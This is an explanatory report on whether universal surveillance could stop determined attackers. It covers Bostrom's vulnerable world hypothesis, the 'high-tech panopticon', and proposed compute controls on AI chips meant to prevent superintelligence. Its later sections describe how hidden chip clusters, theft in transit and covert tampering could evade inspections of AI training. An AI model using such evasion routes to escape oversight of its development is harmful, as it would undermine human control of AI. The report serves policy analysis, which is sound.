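# Can a universal surveillance-and-enforcement regime hold against people determined to evade it?

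## What a universal monitoring regime is and what stability would mean

A universal surveillance-and-enforcement regime would monitor all activity related to some forbidden act, in every country, and have the power to stop or punish that act. No such regime exists. The case for one is that a future invention might allow a small group, or even one person, to kill millions, and courts that punish killers afterwards would be poor protection against that.

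In this report, circumvention means carrying out a forbidden activity without the authorities finding and stopping it in time. A determined actor is a person, group, firm, state or insider willing to make large sacrifices and take high risks to do what the regime forbids.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, and points out that people cannot un-invent things.

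Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because persuading colleagues to stay silent would have meant telling them why, and physicists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. A ban on nuclear physics would have left excluded students guessing at the reason, and some would have guessed right. Confiscation would have failed too, since glass and metal are everywhere. In the more hopeful of Bostrom's two endings, many cities are gone, the survivors do without glass or electricity, and informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions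 enforce the ban.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A 15 percent death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of the people alive at the time.

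The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, all present in today's world. First, states lack the means to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly objects to the act. Every well-run state tries to prevent murder, for example, but murders still happen. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems that involve vital national security interests. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

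Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Under "easy nukes" it would take hundreds of attacks to ruin civilization, but hundreds of strangers could each destroy one city without a common plan. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. If the number could as easily be one as ten, a hundred or a thousand, halving the supply of attackers averts disaster only in the few cases where the full number would have been enough and half would not. Halving is a step of about 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is 5 to 10 percent of a range spanning three to six powers of ten.

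The number of people a regime must stop may also depend on how the regime behaves. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of a society's members, so expanded policing might add to the group it was meant to contain. The paper's main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

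### Why one type of vulnerability calls for watching everyone

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the disaster comes about. In Type 1, modeled on "easy nukes", destruction has become so easy that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. Type 2 disasters result from ordinary motives. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating capability, as they might if a nuclear first strike could disarm an enemy completely. In Type 2b, a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful, as in a far worse version of global warming. Type 0 disasters are accidents, such as physicists running an experiment that nobody knows will destroy the planet.

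Close monitoring of individuals does little about most of these. An accident has no culprit to catch. Polluters do their damage slowly, so a government can hold them to account afterwards and can miss a few without serious harm. In a standoff between states, a government that sees everything within its own borders can still attack its neighbor, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could make such conflicts worse.

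The demand for universal monitoring comes from Type 1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million has values unusual enough to blow up a city even at great personal loss. If everyone could use a technology capable of this, so could they, and nobody can identify them in advance. The technology need not be trivially easy to use if it is destructive enough. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

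### Deterrence and interception

Criminal law works mostly by deterrence, which prevents an act by making its expected punishment outweigh its expected gain. If *p* is the chance of capture, *F* is the harm the punishment does to the offender, and *G* is the gain the offender expects, deterrence works when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. Police can raise *p*, legislators can raise *F*, and for most offenses some affordable combination will deter most people.

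An undeterrable actor is a determined actor whom no threatened punishment would stop. Someone who expects to die in the attack has little to fear from prison, so raising *p* to certainty would not deter them. This is why Bostrom calls deterrence inadequate against the most destructive technologies "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

The remaining task is interception, which means physically stopping an act before it does its harm. The miss rate is the share of forbidden attempts that the regime fails to stop in time. A police force that identified every city-bomber within a day of the explosion would have a perfect record by the usual standard of detective work, but its miss rate would be 100 percent.

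Interception is much harder than detection after the fact. The authorities have to recognize preparations and reach the site before they are complete. Bostrom notes that whether they can do so depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether an observer could distinguish them from behavior that nobody wants to ban. Deterrence still has some value, because each person deterred by the threat of prison is one fewer for the police to intercept.

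### Four kinds of determined actor

Determined actors have little in common beyond their determination, and a measure that stops one may be useless against another.

The argument about Type 1 depends on individuals who cannot be deterred. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, asks for a further distinction between groups that would use mass destruction as a means and those that want it as an end. Governments can bargain with the first kind but can only stop the second, which Brewer expects to be far fewer and, other things equal, less competent and less well connected. That is somewhat reassuring while mass destruction takes skill and organization, but less so under "easy nukes", where incompetence would no longer be much of an obstacle. Bostrom also points to two organizations with considerable resources, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, that sought both nuclear and biological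 weapons.

Fines and lost licenses do deter profit-seeking firms, but even a small gain can tempt them to break the rules. Bostrom guesses that a private saving of less than 1 percent of annual income might lead half the world's population to adopt a practice that harms everyone. His example concerns individuals, but a firm under pressure from competitors is, if anything, less free to act on scruples.

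States have territory, armies and the power to keep secrets, and no police force can arrest them. They would also have to run the local branches of any worldwide regime. A state might defect from an agreement for military advantage, or decline to join for respectable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom treats both kinds of state alike in the case of the single-release pathogen, because a country without adequate monitoring would be a safe haven for attackers, as a failed state can be for pirates, even if its other institutions worked well.

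Another group is insiders, who hold posts within the regime or in the facilities it permits. Brewer argues that once surveillance had closed off other ways of doing harm, malicious people would seek jobs in the surveillance administration. This worry has some historical support. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Bostrom, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Since the 2001 anthrax attacks, the United States has taken more care over who may work with dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies vet these staff. Bostrom sees two gaps in this system. A bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and the vetting focuses on access to materials even though information and technology increasingly matter more.

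### Three senses of stability

Bostrom calls the world stabilized against a particular vulnerability when it has left the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that prevents that vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. A world could therefore be stable against homemade bombs but not against homemade pathogens. Even for a single technology, "stable" can mean three things.

Stability can mean that the regime would stop a single attempt, which the miss rate measures directly. A regime that misses one attempt in a thousand has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping the next one.

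Stability can also mean that the regime would stop repeated attempts over many years. If the regime has a probability *m* of missing any one attempt, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *m*) raised to the power *n*. With a miss rate of one in a thousand and a thousand attempts, that chance is about 37 percent, so even a regime this reliable would more likely than not let at least one attempt through.

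How much that matters depends on the weapon. Civilization could survive a few missed bombers under "easy nukes", though the attacks would be horrific. For a technology that is destructive and easy enough, Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021) that "even a single person evading the surveillance network would be completely unacceptable". The regime must also hold until the vulnerability closes, for instance because an affordable defense becomes available. If no defense is possible, it has to hold indefinitely.

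In the most demanding sense, a stable regime would keep working as the forbidden act becomes cheaper. The calculation above assumed a constant miss rate and a known number of attempts, and falling costs could invalidate both assumptions. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, models this for dangerous AI capabilities. As the cost of reproducing a capability falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and enforcement may eventually require more than the regime can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy behind them doesn't change. A police force that foils one plot has not shown that it could foil a thousand, or keep foiling them once the equipment costs a tenth as much.

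### What Bostrom claims, and where others part company

Bostrom analyzes what it would take to stabilize a vulnerable world. He regards whether the world is vulnerable as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. He gives no overall verdict on whether universal surveillance would be desirable, but writes that the strength of the reason in its favor is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable.

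Readers often miss this, partly because of the paper itself. A commenter accused Tabarrok of mistaking analysis for recommendation in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. Tabarrok admitted some loose wording but pointed to the paper's own policy summary, where Bostrom states that a general ability to deal with inventions of the "easy nukes" kind would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. That is a strong claim about what would be necessary if such inventions are coming, but it leaves open whether they are.

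The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the trend that leads many people to this view. He had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, and he quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend of that kind and did not find one. Sandberg estimates that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon offer about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is evidence against a steady drift towards "easy nukes", but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that whether an easy recipe for catastrophe exists depends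 on current defenses as well as physics. For example, a germ that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in another with better immunity.

Those who accept that the danger is possible still disagree about the remedy. Some think watching everyone could work, drawing on Bostrom's sketch of a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a monitored camera. Christiano (2018) argues in *Surveil things, not people* that authorities can control scarce materials and equipment and leave most people unwatched. Others think falling costs eventually defeat every such regime, so controls of the kind Sytsma models can delay disaster but not prevent it permanently. Tabarrok argues that the danger comes from those who run the regime, and that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if a black ball were coming.

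## The view that monitoring everyone could work

Monitoring everyone is attractive because it seems to require little advance knowledge. Officials can't control a dangerous material without knowing which material matters, or vet dangerous people without knowing whom to vet, and a sudden invention might leave them knowing neither. Secrecy, confiscation and deterrence all fail in the "easy nukes" story, and Bostrom adds that extra caution in one laboratory doesn't affect an attacker elsewhere. The remaining option is to observe the act itself, wherever it happens, in time to stop it.

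Bostrom's paper sketches a fairly complete design for universal monitoring, which gives anyone who thinks it could work something specific to defend. Bostrom does not recommend it, and he acknowledged "huge downsides" in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom calls the design the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras that point in several directions and microphones. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else a state might use such a system. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software interprets the recordings in real time, classifying the wearer's activity, hand movements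 and nearby objects. In most cases, no human sees the recordings.

If the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches on several screens, listens through headphones and chooses a response. The mildest is to ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a rapid-response police unit. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may arrest them.

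Other software and other people monitor the officers to prevent abuse. The system automatically blurs intimate body parts, and it can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. In a variant Bostrom mentions, a hundred random citizens watch an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten of them think it warrants a closer look. A cheaper version would put tags only on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", but it would lose the scheme's main advantage, which is that no one has to know in advance whom to watch.

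Encryption offers little protection against this design. A camera at the wearer's neck sees what the wearer types and what appears on the screen, so the authorities don't need to break ciphers. Five tagged people in a room would also produce five recordings from different angles. Because the first response to an alarm is only a question, a mistaken alarm usually leads to no more than a short conversation with an innocent wearer. The operators could therefore set the software to flag people readily, which would lower the miss rate. But conversations and repeated warnings take time, which a quick attack might not allow.

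### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost around $140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He does not estimate the price of a tag.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) projects 2026 world output of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which allows for the lower prices in poorer countries. IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) puts the population at 8.3 billion. The table compares these figures with those for 2019, when Bostrom's paper appeared and the population was about 7.7 billion.

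| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 per person | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2019, purchasing-power parity | $140.6 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2026, purchasing-power parity | $222.8 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 0.5% |

On these figures, the claim was true in 2019 only at purchasing-power parity, but it is now true at market exchange rates too. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports a later IMF forecast that puts output at market rates above $128 trillion, which barely changes the result. Part of the growth since 2019 is inflation, so keeping the cost to $140 is harder now than it was then. Neither measure suits every expense. Cameras and chips sell at similar prices everywhere, which favors market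 exchange rates, while the officers' wages would follow local prices, which favors purchasing-power parity.

A year has 8,760 hours, so $140 comes to 1.6 cents per hour of monitoring. That has to pay for the device, the data connection, storage, analysis and staff. If the software passed each wearer's feed to an officer for five minutes once a year, the stations would need about 350,000 full-time officers. If it did so once a week, they would need about 18 million, so the budget depends heavily on how often the software flags innocent people.

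Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so save money on police, courts and prisons. That assumes the system works as intended, and it leaves open who would pay. A flat $140 would be a large sum in poor countries, which a universal regime cannot leave out. Still, if the price fell that far, money alone would not rule the scheme out.

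### Which acts it could stop in time

Bostrom sets three conditions for intercepting an act: it takes time to prepare, its steps are observable, and those steps differ from permitted behavior.

These combine into a single condition. Let *s* be the time from the first step that an observer could see and recognize as forbidden to the harm itself. Let *d* be the time the software and the officer need to reach a decision, and *r* the time the police need to reach the place. Interception is possible only if *s* is greater than *d* + *r*. If a preparation takes a year but looks innocent until the last five minutes, *s* is only five minutes.

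Building a nuclear weapon in the real world meets all three of Bostrom's conditions. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The work takes years and large industrial plants, and a private group has no innocent reason to produce weapons-grade uranium. Here *s* is at least months, so police who took a week to respond would still arrive in time. But the panopticon would add least in this case, where its task is easiest, because the world has managed without freedom tags. Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

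One of Bostrom's examples fails on all three counts. He imagines a popular blogger who reads a new biology paper and posts a clever way for anybody to use the result to cause mass destruction. Writing the post takes minutes, and the decisive step is having the idea, which happens in the blogger's head. The typing is visible to a tag, but it looks like any other blogging unless the software can recognize a danger that no official has yet thought of. Other people have read the post by the time an officer has understood it.

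"Easy nukes", Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, lies in between. The tag would record all three objects, but they are in every kitchen, and *s* might be a few minutes. The authorities could lengthen *s* by outlawing an earlier step, such as owning glass. A government can make almost any preparation distinguishable this way if it is willing to ban enough ordinary activities.

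Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of 2019 technology could protect itself against "a considerable chunk" of Type 1 vulnerabilities, in which a few individuals could devastate civilization. That seems reasonable for projects that take a small team months of unusual work, but much less so for anything one person can do in an afternoon with household objects.

### What software could recognize by 2026

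The whole design depends on software to classify behavior, because nobody could employ enough people to watch every feed. Police body cameras are a fair comparison because they also move with the wearer. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026), AI models failed in one case out of four to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. The early stages of building an unfamiliar weapon would presumably be harder to spot than these large, familiar actions.

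A defender of the panopticon can answer that a long project gives the software many chances to detect it. If a preparation had ten recognizable steps, and the software had an independent one-in-four chance of missing each, it would miss all ten about once in a million attempts. But the misses probably would not be independent, because software that misreads a dim, cluttered workshop on Monday will probably misread it on Tuesday. Models may well improve, but a better average score would not make their misses independent.

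New weapons would also be harder to detect. Software can learn to recognize handcuffing from thousands of recordings, but there are no recordings of an invention that nobody has used. Someone would have to tell the developers what to look for, and the officers would need to know enough to judge an alarm. Under "easy nukes", that would mean telling a large workforce that glass, metal and a battery make a bomb. Physicists who wanted to keep the secret faced much the same dilemma in Bostrom's story. So universal monitoring depends on knowing about a weapon in advance, and it might spread that knowledge among the people who do the monitoring.

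The technology for combining records is more mature than the technology for interpreting video. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes software for "real-time crime centers" that lets American police pool huge amounts of data and greatly extends their reach. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) reports that AI is changing how police investigate crimes and monitor citizens while regulators struggle to keep up. Body cameras that analyze video live are also under discussion. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) opens with an imagined scene at a county fair, where a voice points out a possible match for a missing girl in the crowd.

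All of this is local policing. At national scale, governments and companies hold vast stores of data, but no country makes its whole population wear cameras. Nielsen remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen. China is the usual example of a state that acts on such data. In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, the researcher Ben Garfinkel described provinces where cameras recognized jaywalkers and the authorities fined them automatically, but he did not consider such measures very significant yet. A system that fines jaywalkers needs to catch only enough of them to change habits, whereas one that stops mass murderers has to catch nearly all of them, including those who prepare indoors.

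### When a sensor goes dark

Monitoring lapses when batteries run out or networks fail. A determined actor may need only one lapse, so a system with any gaps might seem useless against the people it is meant to stop.

The natural reply is that when everyone is monitored, a gap in the monitoring is itself grounds for suspicion. Bostrom's rules support this because they let people take off the tag only in places with adequate sensors, which in his sketch include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. Anywhere else, a tag that stopped transmitting would mean either a fault or an offense, and an officer could investigate at once.

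The signal's usefulness depends on how rare innocent gaps are. If each tag failed for a total of one hour a year, making it about 99.99 percent reliable, some 950,000 of the 8.3 billion wearers would be out of sight at any moment, nearly all of them innocently. The police could not visit them all, but other people's tags would still show many of them, and software could rank the rest by the length of the gap, the place and the wearer's past record. The reply is therefore convincing for slow projects, because someone who needed months of privacy would leave a pattern of gaps that ordinary faults rarely produce. It is weak for quick ones, because a person who needed only twenty minutes would leave a single gap among the 950,000 and would probably have finished before an inspector arrived.

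It also covers only the gaps that the system can detect. A camera that works but shows nothing informative raises no alarm. Some gaps would probably be official, because armies, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories would ask for exemptions. Insiders there would work in places where a lack of surveillance data was normal. The largest gaps would be countries that refused to join. Everyone would notice those, but sending an inspector would not close them.

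### Drift or crash program

Bostrom describes two ways a society might arrive at such a system. One is by gradual drift, as monitoring becomes cheaper every year and people accept it because it gives them convenient apps or helps the police prevent child abuse and small terrorist attacks. Companies want it for advertising and for charging different customers different prices, and authoritarian governments want it for suppressing opponents. Eventually society is only "one more turn of the screw" away from the panopticon.

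The data pooling that NPR describes fits this account. But surveillance that grows by drift best covers people who do not mind being visible. The final step, compelling those who do mind, would be much bigger than the earlier ones.

The alternative is a crash program after a disaster. Bostrom expects that once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support even a policy that locked up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He mentions preemptively imprisoning anyone with a greater than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At the 1 percent threshold, that would mean imprisoning about 99 innocent people for every plotter. Monitoring everyone by camera might seem gentler than such a policy.

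A crash program requires a disaster that civilization survives and understands. "Easy nukes" would cause several such disasters, but a single release of a pathogen that killed billions might not be one. Bostrom also thinks the panopticon would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it on standby. That would save years, but it would also leave a tool of oppression ready for whoever took power. And the system would have no record of what people had collected or prepared before the authorities switched it on.

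### Monitoring that reveals only violations

Most of what a freedom tag recorded would be of no use in preventing mass murder. Garfinkel's model for a system that would report only violations is the bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything in it. If a dog sniffs the bag instead, the officer learns only whether it contains a bomb, assuming the dog never makes mistakes. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, which makes it hard for the officer to lie about the reason for a search.

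Garfinkel thinks software could often do the dog's job. It can screen data before any human looks at it and keep reliable logs, and its error rate can be measured, which is hard to do for an individual officer's hunches. It is also less prone to some human abuses. For example, employees of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, looked up their partners and former partners often enough that the practice had a name, "LoveInt".

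Cryptography can go further. A technique called secure multiparty computation lets several organizations analyze data together without showing it to one another. For example, three firms might want to know their combined sales without revealing their individual figures. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each firm then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The three announcements add up to the true total, yet no firm has seen another's figure. More elaborate versions can carry out any computation.

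In Garfinkel's example, someone has robbed three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the records of three cell towers, covering tens of thousands of people, and search for a name that appears in all three. Researchers showed in 2014 how to find the names common to all three lists without revealing the rest, so the police might learn only one or two names. A 2015 protocol finds mismatches between one company's reported purchases and another's reported sales, a sign of tax fraud, without exposing their accounts. Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had already used it.

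Another tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Police forces often say they cannot publish their rules for selecting suspects because people would then find ways around them. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency could use such a proof to show that it was applying the rule the public had approved, while keeping the rule itself secret.

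Nielsen has a larger ambition, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provable" he means mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is hopeful because past surveillance systems served the regime and had little outside oversight or competition, so designers have hardly explored the alternatives. That is a reason to look for a design, but Nielsen leaves the design to later work.

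The cryptography offers narrow guarantees. If the participants do not collude beyond the protocol's limit, it reveals only the agreed answer, and an agency can prove that it followed the agreed rule. The cryptography cannot show that the rule is good, that the records are true or that the sensors captured everything. It also cannot stop officials from running a second, unprotected system alongside it. Processing protected data takes far more computation than processing plain data, which is a serious handicap for continuous video on a budget of 1.6 cents an hour.

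Safeguards can also slow the response. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which the system operates only if several independent parties give permission. Each permission adds to *d*, the time to reach a decision, and a corrupt or absent party could block an urgent decision. Granting permission in advance for clearly defined emergencies would reduce the delay, but people would have to define each emergency before seeing it. That is easy for a question like the one about the three banks, which has an exact answer in existing records, but nobody knows how to write an equally exact test for whether a person at a workbench is preparing to kill a million people.

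## The view that controlling scarce materials and equipment is enough

An exact test is much easier to write for an object than for a person's intentions. An inspector can weigh plutonium or count computer chips without forming an opinion about their owner. Christiano considers the possibility that one person's share of humanity's resources, used freely, might become enough to destroy the world easily. He thinks society would need to change significantly to cope, and in the title of his post he proposes surveilling things instead of people.

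The idea depends on scarce inputs, meaning materials, machines or skills that an activity needs and that few suppliers provide. If a forbidden act requires one, the authorities can guard it and ignore everyone who never handles it. They can also act when somebody first tries to obtain it, perhaps years before a weapon is used, whereas officers monitoring a universal surveillance system might recognize the weapon only minutes before its use.

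### The nuclear model

Governments have long controlled nuclear weapons by guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the 191 parties agree not to supply such material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can track the material. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. By comparison, Bostrom's panopticon would need a device for each of 8.3 billion people.

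Fissile material is unusually well suited to control, since every nuclear bomb needs some and very few people can make it. The controls have held better against private groups than against states. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it.

### Why new AI chips are traceable

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want governments to treat AI chips somewhat like fissile material. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips, and very few firms can make those chips.

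Production begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Probably only two or three plants in the world support the production process behind most AI chips, so another three plants' worth of capacity would be hard to hide. The logic chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Finally, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer, a step called advanced packaging.

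Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of these components goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips.

| Component or step | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
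| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity in 2025 |

These shares suggest placing inspectors at memory and packaging plants, which serve AI almost exclusively. Most advanced wafers become parts for phones, personal computers and other products, so an inspector at a wafer plant would have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger flow. If inspectors recorded a serial number for every chip leaving a packaging line, they could check that the number produced equals the number installed, in transit or destroyed.

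The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require tracking each new chip from fabrication to a registered data center. Any plant whose production inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Countries inside the agreement could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would be refused by default. The rules for manufacturing equipment are stricter because a chip wears out in a few years, while a factory can keep supplying a country long after that country has left the agreement.

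The supply chain is not a complete monopoly, because China has its own emerging chip industry. New controls also do not reach goods that suppliers have already delivered. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American rules restricted the trade.

### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

The proposal aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. A technical body would run the inspections, and an executive council would oversee it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China.

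The main rules are compute thresholds, which restrict AI training according to how many floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) it uses. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it first, give inspectors access to the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission.

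The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computing developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Many developers have published their models, and nobody can recall the copies, so the agreement limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, lists one that would start its ban at 10^25 operations and two that would start at 10^27. Scher and colleagues choose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because better methods will get more out of the same computing.

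Inspectors cannot see operations from outside a building, so the agreement also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that limit by accident.

The hardware limit follows from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster at the limit could therefore complete a training run that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

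Governments would have 120 days to find their countries' larger clusters and bring them into registered facilities. They would submit a register listing each cluster's location, chip types and quantities, and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

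Inside the facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and sometimes rerun a declared task to check that it gave the declared result. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that report on their own use could eventually replace many of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect that it will take another two to five years to develop a version secure against covert tampering by governments.

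The agreement provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection requires consensus on the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The proposal partly makes up for this by letting both countries continue their own intelligence gathering and by offering asylum to whistleblowers, but the formal check is still weakest for the two countries with the most chips.

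### Three tasks of different difficulty

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of any such agreement into three tasks. The authorities must prevent the misuse of chips they already monitor, keep new chips from leaving the system, and find hidden chips. For each task, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the project size below which a measure stops working.

The difficulty of detecting misuse of monitored chips depends relatively little on project size because inspectors know where every chip is. A forbidden project that needs 100 chips in a monitored building is no better hidden than one that needs 10,000. In the worst case, the operator can cut power to the whole building from a single point.

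Much the same is true of new chips. If inspectors record each chip at the factory, a single missing chip leaves a gap in the records, so they don't need to notice a large shipment or electricity bill. Theft in transit is a more serious problem when a project needs only a few chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no particular cluster size at which tracking fails. A secret chip factory would be a greater concern if less advanced chips became good enough, but they argue that it would still be larger and easier to find than the small clusters it supplied.

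Size still affects how much effort both tasks take. When a dangerous project needs fewer chips, more people can attempt it, and the authorities have more potential violators to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten base their conclusion about feasibility partly on an assumption from Scher and colleagues that a regime of inspectors, cameras and power cutoffs is technically sufficient. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, as well as legal and commercial obstacles.

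Hidden chips are harder to control because the authorities do not know where to look. Large data centers have conspicuous signs, such as heat and power use, but detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is far above the agreement's limit of 16. At the speed assumed for the smaller cluster, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the banned 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

The tasks also affect one another. If every new chip enters the system, the authorities have to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began, and that stock shrinks as chips wear out. An early agreement would therefore leave fewer hidden chips to find. Koopmanschap and Barten observe, however, that the eight proposals they compare focus mostly on chips already under control and less on the other two tasks.

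### Verifying a ban on research

Limiting chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that would undermine inspections. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

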